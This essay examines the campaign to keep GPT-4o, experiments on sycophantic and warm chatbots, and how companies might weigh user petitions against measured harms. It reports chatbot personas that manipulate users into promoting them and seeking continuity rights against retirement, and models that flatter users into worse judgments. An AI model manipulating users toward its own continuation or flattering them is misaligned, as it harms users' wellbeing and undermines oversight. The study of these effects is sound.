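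*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that some chatbots take on "personas" that persuade users to promote certain interests, including by getting more such personas to "awaken". CivAI's *Parasitic AI* adds that these users often become advocates for AI rights, above all a right to memory and continuity. Retiring a model would conflict with that right. The LessWrong essay describes many of the cases as fairly benign, with psychosis as the exception. One reader objected that such users may think they are helping fellow sentient beings in danger, which would make them misguided altruists rather than hosts to a parasite.

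The essay relies on cases its author came across, so it can't show how common the pattern is. The pattern probably doesn't explain most of #keep4o. In Wu's collection, only 12 percent of the posts with demands made broader claims about rights and welfare, and that category includes the rights of human users.

### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners object that this line of thought dismisses reasonable people as ill. In its press release, the #keep4o Community rejected the words "addiction" and "delusion" and said its members used GPT-4o as a "cognitive prosthetic". About 13 percent of the posts with demands in Wu's collection included objections to such labels. In the same press release, the group accused OpenAI of encouraging the attachment it later warned about. When the company launched GPT-4o, Altman posted only the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an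 AI.

The campaigners are right that the argument about recruitment can be applied too broadly. If protesting against a model's removal were enough to show that the model had manipulated people, no protest could ever count in a model's favor. How someone came to hold a belief also does not settle whether it is true. OpenAI did remove GPT-4o without notice in August 2025, so a complaint about that would be just as valid if a chatbot had drafted it.

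Researchers can check some of the campaign's claims without relying on anyone's testimony. Keeman and Keeman tested the common complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through the same 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times each. An automated system then scored the 2,100 replies out of 10:

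| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Chance could explain the differences in empathy but probably not the other differences. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had noticed a real change but misnamed it. The change, they say, was that the newer models were more alert to danger and more inclined to give advice. In the conversation with a self-harming minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for noticing the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

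The finding about empathy is weaker than the one about crises. A language model did the scoring, and surface style can bias such scores. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the models that paying users received in place of GPT-4o. Most importantly, a ten-message script cannot reproduce months of conversation with a companion, which many campaigners said they had lost.

### Influence without money

At FDA hearings, the usual worry is that a drug's maker has paid the speakers or their organizations. That worry applies poorly to #keep4o, because the campaign opposed the seller's decision. If something distorted the campaigners' judgment, it was more likely the product itself, which is harder to correct for. An official can ask who paid for a patient's travel and then listen more closely to patients who paid their own way. But everyone who knows GPT-4o well has spent a long time talking to it, so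 a company can't find equally experienced users whom the model hasn't influenced.

Patients who depend on a strong painkiller may be a closer comparison. They know better than anyone how much it relieves their pain, but dependence gives them another reason to want it. Testimony from current users, however honest, can't establish whether GPT-4o is addictive, and neither can this comparison.

In an August 2025 post that Kellogg reproduces, Altman contrasted people who make progress toward their own goals with people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away" from their longer-term well-being. Both groups would tell OpenAI that the model helps them.

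Surveying the same people again after several months without the model might help show whether they had lost a useful aid or a harmful attachment. Someone who had lost a useful aid should still be struggling with the tasks it made easier, while someone whose attachment had been harmful might be sleeping better or seeing more of their friends. GPT-4o's retirement made such a follow-up possible, but the campaign published its survey a week before the model left ChatGPT. Other changes in people's lives over those months could also affect the results of a follow-up. Randomly assigning people to different models would deal with that problem, since those changes should then affect each group about equally.

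## Experiments on what users prefer and how it affects them

Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to chatbots that varied in how much they flattered users, then measured the participants' judgment, their relationships and their opinion of the chatbot. These experiments test an assumption behind most campaigns to keep a model, that people who want it back are better off with it. However, no experiment has randomly assigned GPT-4o's devotees to keep or lose the model.

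### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people can prefer a model that misleads them. The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers, and the models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

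Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had found them at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

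| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the two experiments that varied only the AI's replies, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. A company that relied on these ratings would have chosen the model that made people less willing to apologize.

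The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. This matters little for the imagined conflicts, where the flattering reply contradicted a clear consensus. But in the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and the critical chatbot may have given them worse advice than the flattering one.

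Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which set out several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person than those who talked to the neutral one, and no worse at seeing that person's side. This does not contradict the findings of Cheng's team, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologize. But the result suggests that part of the difference Cheng's team found came from criticism making people reconsider. If so, a company that only removes the flattery will get a smaller improvement than one whose model is willing to disagree.

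### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim's team also ran one of the few longer trials. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about situations where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

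By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups did not differ in general mood or in time spent with other people, although those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better right after each conversation.

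A fifth of a point is a small difference, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. But random assignment makes it unlikely that lonelier people ended up with the flattering chatbot. The effects were also no larger among people with weak social ties, which suggests that isolated users are not the only ones at risk. The chatbots did not remember earlier conversations, so a companion that remembers its user might have a stronger effect.

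### How much flattery people want

The same team let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Other experiments found that people don't want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some consulted an ordinary AI model or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

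Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two made deliberately sycophantic. In one study, about 200 people each discussed public policy with one version. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default. With only about 50 people per version in each study, small differences in ratings could have gone undetected. In a separate test with a simulated user who kept disputing the model's answers, the accuracy-first version gave the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the default 59.6 percent and the most sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

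These results are consistent if people like roughly as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide, so that they miss it when it is gone but don't want much more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar. This preference would also explain why ChatGPT users ridiculed the most flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and then campaigned for a milder one in August.

People are also worse at noticing sycophancy when a chatbot's tone is restrained. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it shifted its position toward the user's. Shifting made people trust a complimentary chatbot less but a neutral-sounding one more. A company that responds to complaints by cutting the compliments could therefore end up with a model that is just as sycophantic and more convincing.

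Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also provides the best evidence that a somewhat sycophantic model can still help. Their ordinary model mostly offered arguments for what people were already inclined to do, but consulting it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations and made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that it would push people further apart. Even the more sycophantic model did not push people further apart than having no chatbot did.

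The type of decision may explain why these results are so much more reassuring than those on personal conflicts. A model has a lot of information about investing that the user may lack, and some of it reaches the user despite the flattery. When a user describes a quarrel with her sister, the model has only her account of it. Many of GPT-4o's defenders used it for personal conversations, so the findings on conflicts are probably more relevant to them.

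### What happens when developers train a model to be warmer

Campaigners usually say they want warmth, which need not include flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer also makes it flatter users more. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations more warmly, without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

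The warmer models made more mistakes on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. If a user writes that she has had an awful week and believes antibiotics will cure her cold, a warmer model is more likely to agree with her, just when she may be least inclined to check.

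Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the errors, although the two sets of replies may have differed in other ways.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with the original replies for one version of each model and warmer replies for the other. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warmer ones, and sometimes more. For example, one model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell by nine points either way. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between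 casual conversations and factual tests.

The rebuttal's comparison is also flawed, because it pairs rewritten warm replies with other replies left as ChatGPT first wrote them, in 2023 or earlier. Training a newer model to imitate an older one's answers could make it worse, and rewriting could have improved the warm answers enough to hide any harm from warmth. It would be fairer to rewrite both sets, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did. The rebuttal also provides little evidence about sycophancy, because its three models already gave the sycophantic answer to more than 90 percent of the test questions before training, which left little room for them to get worse.

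In another experiment, Shi's team trained models on examples that were more similar to the tests. Some models learned to be warm in every situation. Others learned to vary their tone, such as being direct in mathematics, firm when a user sought agreement and warm when giving emotional support. Scores on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure changed as follows.

| Model | Before training | Warm about everything | Tone fitted to the subject |
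|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three models became less honest when trained to be warm about everything, so the rebuttal's own data support a narrower version of the original warning. How much honesty a model loses depends on where the developer applies warmth.

### Keeping the warmth and losing the sycophancy

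Several experiments suggest that a model can be both warm and candid. Cheng's team wrote some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a machine-like one. With both good and bad advice, the style made no detectable difference to how people judged their own behavior or whether they wanted to make amends.

People can also tell the elements of sycophancy apart. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When participants rated chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic, the two kinds had very different scores for agreement and obsequiousness but only moderately different scores for excitement. A company could probably keep much of a model's enthusiasm while making it less likely to agree uncritically.

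The best test on current models comes from Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. An AI system played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, and another judged whether the model had given in (sycophancy) and whether it had ignored the user's feelings (coldness). The table shows how often two models failed under different instructions. The sycophancy figures come from 390 conversations and the coldness figures from 110.

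| Instructions to the model | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Be accurate and acknowledge feelings | 8.2% | At most 0.9% | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The middle row supports a common complaint from GPT-4o's defenders, that companies make models colder when they try to make them safer. All eight models that Pulipaka's team tested became colder when told to put accuracy first, though the change in three of them could have been due to chance. The last row shows that most of this loss of warmth is avoidable, although some sycophancy remains. The researchers wrote the instructions for that row with their own scoring rules in mind, so the same approach may work less well elsewhere. Their simulated conversations were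 also short, and 94 percent of the sycophantic failures they identified came after the model's first reply, so sycophancy could be much harder to prevent in a relationship lasting months.

Nobody has tested whether GPT-4o's defenders would be happy with a warm model that contradicted them when necessary. If they were, OpenAI could give them most of what they ask for at little risk. If they rejected it, that would suggest that GPT-4o's tendency to agree with them was part of its appeal.

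### GPT-4o and its successors compared

In Keeman and Keeman's March 2026 assessment, GPT-5-mini on average matched GPT-4o on empathy and was better at noticing crises, but the results differed widely between conversations. GPT-4o's scores for noticing a crisis varied about twice as much as GPT-5-mini's. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

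Keeman and Keeman suggest that this unpredictability made GPT-4o lovable, because people remember the few replies that moved them and forget the rest. This is a guess, since no users took part in the study. GPT-4o's empathy scores also varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. The first author founded the company that runs the automated scoring system, and no human experts have checked the scores.

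Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the versions that people actually used. Research assistants opened ChatGPT accounts and pasted in messages from an AI system playing a user with conspiracy theories, grand scientific ideas or signs of mania. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model, and two people graded every reply. GPT-4o scored about three times as high per turn as GPT-5 on a measure of harmful behavior that combines flattery, escalation, support for delusions and harmful advice. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

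| | Keeman and Keeman | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4o tested | Listed only as "GPT-4o", through the API | ChatGPT's own version, in the app and through the API |
| Compared with | o4-mini and GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 Instant |
| Better in the newer models | Noticing a crisis | Less flattery, escalation and support for delusions |
| Worse in the newer models | Avoiding unsafe advice, reliability | Neither overall measure |
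| No clear change | Empathy, consistency, boundaries with the user | How often the model suggested outside help |

Kirgis's team also ran the conversations through the API, where GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as in the app and hardly ever suggested outside help. Safety routing might explain part of this gap, since another model may have written some of the app's replies if routing was running during the tests. When the researchers repeated a test through the API two months later, the results reversed. Most comparisons of GPT-4o with other models rely on the API, so they may not describe what ChatGPT's users experienced.

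In OpenAI's own comparison in October 2025, clinicians reviewed answers to difficult messages about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, and found 39 to 52 percent fewer unsuitable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose both the messages and the standard for judging the answers, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Still, this result and the one from Kirgis's team both indicate that GPT-4o, even if it was no less kind, was probably the riskier model for people in a fragile state.

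### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

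The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the results do not establish that heavy use is harmful. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. The conditions the researchers did assign had small and mixed effects. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, about as much as after talking to another person, and that this continued over a week. But relief after each conversation may not make people less lonely overall. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran trials, some lasting a month, with more than 3,500 people in all, varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. They found signs that people went on wanting to use it, but no discernible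 benefit to their psychological or social health.

The last result matters most for judging campaigns because it means people can keep wanting a chatbot that isn't improving their lives. It does not show that the chatbot was hurting them. People also keep wanting novels and football matches, which aren't usually expected to provide a clinical benefit.

### Losing a companion

Studies of Replika, the companion app that removed erotic role-play in 2023, give the best idea of how a sudden change affects attached users. Keeman and Keeman describe a Harvard Business School study in which users reported a more satisfying relationship with their Replika than with anyone except close family. About 37 percent called it a partner. After the change, users described loss, betrayal and emotional harm. Zhu and colleagues found reactions resembling grief.

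This distress harms users, and a company that removes a model without notice is partly responsible for it. But the distress is poor evidence that the relationship was good for the user, since people also grieve for partners who treated them badly. These studies also don't show how long the distress lasts. A gradual retirement might prevent much of the harm if most people recover within weeks, but if many are still struggling a year later, they may have lost something that nothing else in their lives replaced.

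### OpenAI's estimates of crisis and attachment

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis or unusual attachment in a typical week. The counts below assume 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
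| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of the crises. About 5 percent of American adults say in surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from many such people however it responds.

The estimates are also uncertain, because OpenAI was looking for rare events and used its own definitions. Suppose its detector finds every attached user but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. If it flags 0.15 percent of users in total, about two-thirds of those flags are wrong. A detector can also miss people, especially those whose attachment shows only over months of ordinary-looking messages.

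OpenAI did not break the figures down by model, which is the main problem with using them to judge the GPT-4o campaign. Only paying customers could still choose GPT-4o by then, so even if attachment was ten times as common among its users as among everyone else, the overall figure would be only slightly higher. A breakdown would still need careful interpretation, because attached users were the most likely to seek out GPT-4o after August.

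### What users can and cannot judge for themselves

Most people in these experiments were paid participants talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. The campaigners had chosen GPT-4o and often used it for months, during which it retained information from their earlier conversations. Long use could worsen the harms as dependence grows, but it could also bring benefits that a short trial would miss, such as a nervous person slowly gaining the confidence to make phone calls.

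Short trials are also too small to detect rare but serious harm. Each group in the three-week trial had about 340 people. If a model seriously harmed one in every 1,000 users, a group that size would have about a 70 percent chance of including none of them. At the same rate, 100,000 people would be harmed among 100 million users. Court cases and support groups are better at revealing this kind of harm.

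Users' accounts can show how a model makes them feel and how much they would miss it, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' posts, found people who valued ChatGPT's validation as an accessible form of therapy. Others said constant validation can leave people isolated, because they feel justified in cutting off anyone who disagrees. Both groups may be right about themselves, but someone who is cutting people off in this way would probably describe the chatbot as supportive.

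A company should trust a user's preference more when the user can check the result. A programmer finds out whether the code runs, and an autistic user who rehearses phone calls with GPT-4o finds out whether the calls go better. But someone who asks whether to stop speaking to his brother may never learn what would have happened after a franker answer, and the experiments on personal conflicts suggest that he will rate the flattering one higher.

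## How AI companies should weigh user campaigns

A company that receives a petition to keep an old model has to decide how much weight to give it. GPT-4o's defenders thought OpenAI should do what they asked, while some of the model's critics thought the protest was itself a reason to do the opposite. An FDA official took an intermediate view during the dispute over the drug eteplirsen. He thought people who use a product are the best source on some questions about it and a poor source on others.

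### Deferring to users

The #keep4o Community argued that paying adults should get the model they selected. Adults choose their friends, their religion and how much to drink without having to prove that these choices are good for them, and it is hard to see why choosing a chatbot should be different. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It says it values autonomy and intellectual freedom, so it does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. A company with that policy needs a good reason to overrule users' choice of model.

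Users also know things that a company can't see, such as whether a phone call they rehearsed with a chatbot went well.

Removing a model is itself harmful. Luo and Chen Ying Claude (2026), whose work Wu summarizes, call it "dispossession" because it can break up relationships and habits that existing law and ethics do little to protect. Wu also cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users, whose relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually. If their model were retired, such users would have to start again with a replacement, however capable, because no other company sells the original.

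People might choose differently if they could see the consequences. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to apologize, and the person waiting for the apology had no say. A defender of users' choice can reply that a company should tell adults about the risks and let them decide, because a company with money at stake is badly placed to judge anyone's deeper interests and could excuse almost any interference by claiming that users would thank it later.

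That reply is convincing for adults who understand the risk and would bear most of it themselves. It is much weaker for a man whose chatbot has persuaded him that he has made a great discovery, because he will assume the warning applies to other people. Users also need to know how large the risk is to make an informed choice, and OpenAI never published an estimate of how often GPT-4o seriously harmed someone.

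### Resisting organized pressure

The OpenAI employee known as roon opposed the protesters, calling GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoping it would die soon. Terre also opposed them and thought the protest showed how well the model had shaped its users into defending it.

A campaign can mislead a company even if everyone in it is honest. Campaigns leave out most of the people a model has harmed, and users become devoted to models that flatter them, so the worse of two models could easily have the bigger petition. A company that gives in within a day, as OpenAI did in August 2025, also teaches its own staff that a product survives by making people attached to it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, warns that it is easy to create technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term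 detriment". It does not argue for ignoring users, but anyone who accepts the warning has a reason to distrust popularity as evidence that a model is good for them.

This view is flawed because no user could ever disprove it. It would also have led to a bad decision in April 2025, when a company that ignored public pressure would have kept the update that made its model flatter users.

Complaints about something a product encourages deserve more trust than requests for more of it. The April complaints were of this kind, because users objected to flattery, which people often enjoy. People who favor resisting campaigns can fairly point to this difference, but it justifies giving other campaigns less weight, not dismissing them. A company that has measured a model's harms can cite the measurements when it refuses a petition, without speculating about the petitioners' state of mind. If it hasn't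 measured them, it can't use the petitioners' devotion as evidence of harm instead.

### Using campaigns as evidence on some questions

Ellis Unger, the FDA official who appealed against the approval of the drug eteplirsen, said the purpose of listening to patients was to learn what matters to them, not to approve drugs on "anecdotal testimony that is not corroborated by data" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). By the same distinction, a user campaign is good evidence of what people use a chatbot for, which of its qualities they would miss and how much trouble switching would cause them, but poor evidence of how often the model reinforces a user's delusion.

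Unger's line is too simple, though, because users are often the first to notice that a product is dangerous. The strange emails Altman received in March 2025 and the jokes about soggy cereal a month later were both warnings about safety. These examples support Wu's argument that users' experience can help identify a model's effects after release.

AI companies should treat reports of harm and reports of benefit differently. One well-documented case of a model encouraging a delusion is enough to justify an investigation, even if ten thousand customers are satisfied, because their satisfaction does not show that such cases are rare.

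With that amendment, Unger's view is the most defensible, and it would have led to sensible decisions in both episodes of 2025. In April, OpenAI would have responded to the complaints by testing the update for sycophancy, and the test would very likely have confirmed them. In August, the protest would have counted as good evidence that OpenAI had given people no time to adjust and had underestimated what they were losing. Those were reasons to bring GPT-4o back for a while, but not evidence that it was safe to keep indefinitely.

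A company could still abuse this approach by thanking campaigners for their feedback and then doing what it had always intended. No principle can prevent this, but procedures like those the FDA has developed over decades can make it harder.

### What carries over from the FDA

Much of the FDA's experience applies directly to AI companies. Sincere testimony from a selected group is misleading whether the product is a drug or a chatbot, and protest makes it harder to delay a decision but doesn't make either product safer. Conditions on access can also work for both. However, the FDA and AI companies are very different institutions.

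| | FDA | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the product | Does not sell it | Sells it and keeps the income |
| Public hearings | Often holds them for difficult cases and keeps a record | Has no established public hearing |
| Evidence before release | Normally requires controlled trials | Chooses its own tests, with no required trials of long-term effects |
| Speed | Takes months to review a product | Can change a model overnight |
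| Range of options | Approves, restricts or refuses each product | Can offer several personalities at once |

An AI company that says it has listened to its users deserves less trust than the FDA would for the same claim, because when the company restores a popular model, outsiders have no transcript to check and can't tell whether it found the users' arguments persuasive or just wanted their subscriptions.

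AI companies can change a model overnight, which makes mistakes easier to correct but also makes evidence go out of date quickly. The results of one test by Kirgis's team reversed within two months. Evidence from a drug trial stays relevant for longer because the drug itself doesn't change.

Companies can avoid some conflicts between users by offering several personalities. OpenAI observed in April 2025 that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and with a choice, people who like brisk answers and people who like chatty ones can both get what they prefer. Choice does less for safety, since many people will pick a sycophantic chatbot when offered one. A company can let users choose the tone and still require the chatbot to tell them when they are wrong, whichever personality they pick.

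Before retiring a model, an AI company could also ask for volunteers among its regular users and randomly choose half of them to switch two months early, an opportunity that drug regulators rarely get. It could then compare the two groups' sleep, work and contact with friends. The volunteers might not be typical users. A few might suffer from the early switch, so the company would need to offer support and let people drop out.

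### How the FDA turns patients' views into evidence

At patient-focused drug development meetings, people with a particular disease tell the FDA about living with it and about its treatments. Because the meetings are about the disease, the FDA can learn what patients need without asking them to defend a particular company's drug. An AI company could likewise ask autistic users what they need from a chatbot before it decides which model to retire. If it asked after deciding, users would take the question as a request to testify about that model.

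Meetings still attract people who want to speak, and they don't produce numbers. A preference study produces them by asking a larger group how much risk they would accept for a stated benefit. The FDA's device center sponsored one on obesity, in which researchers surveyed 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30. RTI, a research institute involved in the work, writes in *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* that the study aimed to measure the tradeoffs patients would make among the benefits, harms and other features of weight-loss devices.

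The researchers used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products. For example, one device might reduce a person's weight by 10 percent but kill one patient in 10,000, while another reduces it by 5 percent and kills nobody. Anyone who picks the first device values the extra weight loss more than avoiding that risk. By varying the features over many choices, researchers can estimate how much each one matters.

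The team used the answers to build a tool that estimates either the smallest weight loss for which patients would accept a device's risks, or the highest risk of death they would tolerate for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would need to lose about 10 percent of total body weight and keep it off for five years to accept a 0.01 percent risk of death.

In January 2015 the FDA considered the survey before approving Maestro, an implant that uses electrical pulses to block signals in the vagus nerve. BioCentury's *FDA uses patient preference data to approve obesity device* (2015) reports that the approval covered adults with a BMI of about 40 to 45, or of 35 to 39.9 if they also had an obesity-related condition. Patients also had to have failed to lose weight in a supervised program within the past five years. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving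 Obesity Device* reports that the device had missed the goals of its main trial and that the agency relied partly on patients' willingness to take risks. RTI says it is impossible to know how much the survey influenced the decision.

This use of the survey was reasonable if the FDA was deciding whether a benefit smaller than the company had aimed for was still worth the risk. It would have been a mistake if the FDA was unsure whether Maestro worked, because people who have never used a device can't establish whether it works by saying how much they want it to.

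Preference studies are also useful when patients disagree. Ho et al. (2016) write in *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* that one purpose of such data is to find subgroups for whom a different decision would be right. A regulator can then approve a risky device for the people who would accept its risks, instead of averaging their preferences with everyone else's.

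The method has spread slowly. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reports that by 2020 the FDA had used preference data in only five completed device decisions, partly because researchers were unsure how to design suitable studies. In 2016, *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments* described the agency's drug center as having taken a more qualitative approach than its device center. Researchers still run such studies for the FDA's use, including *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss* (Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2025).

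An AI company could ask people to choose between a warm chatbot that seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year and a plainer one that harms one in 50,000. The answers would be far more informative than a petition, because people can sign a petition without saying what they would give up. But the company would need to know the real rates to apply the answers, and it would have to ask about different risks together. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) point out in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* that people who would accept each of several risks alone may not accept all of them at once. For example, a user might accept some bad advice or some dependence on the chatbot, but not both.

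### A worked retention decision

Once a company has estimates of benefit and harm, it can combine them. Suppose an imaginary company, Wren, is deciding whether to keep an old chatbot for another year or move its users to a newer one. All the numbers here are invented.

- *N*, the number of people who use the old model, is 100,000.
- *b*, the value to the average user of having the old model for the year instead of the new one, is $100.
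- *r*, the cost of removal for the average user, including distress and time spent adjusting, is $50. Wren expects people to drift to newer models during the year, so keeping the old one avoids this cost instead of postponing it.
- *K*, the cost of running the old model for the year, is $3 million.
- *L*, the value Wren places on preventing one severe harm, such as a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital, is $1 million.
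- *h* is the number of extra severe harms per user per year, compared with the new model.

Keeping the model does more good than harm if

*N* × (*b* + *r*) − *K* > *N* × *h* × *L*

The left side is $15 million minus $3 million, or $12 million. At $1 million each, 12 severe harms would cancel that out, so the break-even rate is 12 per 100,000 users. In general, it is

*h* = (*b* + *r* − *K*/*N*) / *L*

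If Wren's best estimate is 20 extra severe harms a year, keeping the model for everyone would do $8 million more harm than good. Wren should then retire it or find a way to reduce the harm.

Wren might restrict access, much as the FDA did with alosetron. Suppose it excludes minors and people who have shown signs of a crisis, about 20,000 users who would have suffered 15 of the 20 severe harms. The remaining 80,000 users gain $12 million, or $9 million after running costs, and suffer five severe harms. The break-even rate falls slightly, to about 11 per 100,000, because fewer people share the running cost. But the actual rate of severe harm falls much further, from 20 per 100,000 to about six, so keeping the model is now worthwhile.

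| Decision | Users with access | Benefit after running cost | Extra severe harms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the model | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| Keep it for everyone | 100,000 | $12 million | 20 | −$8 million |
| Keep it with restrictions | 80,000 | $9 million | 5 | +$4 million |
| Keep it for everyone, if there are twice as many users | 200,000 | $27 million | 40 | −$13 million |

The restrictions have to exclude the users who are most vulnerable. If the 20,000 excluded users were no more vulnerable than the rest, 16 harms would remain and Wren would still do better to retire the model. Keeping the model is at least as good as retiring it only if the excluded fifth of users account for at least 11 of the 20 harms.

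Suppose a petition to save the model grows from 10,000 signatures to 40,000. The calculation changes only if Wren learns something from the petition about how many users there are, what they gain or how often they come to harm. If Wren learns that the model has twice as many users as it thought, the case for keeping it for everyone gets weaker, because at 20 harms per 100,000 each additional user adds more expected harm than benefit. The campaigners would do better to show that users value the model more than Wren assumed. At that rate of harm, *b* and *r* would have to add up to $230 instead of $150 to justify keeping the model for everyone, and a preference study could test whether they do.

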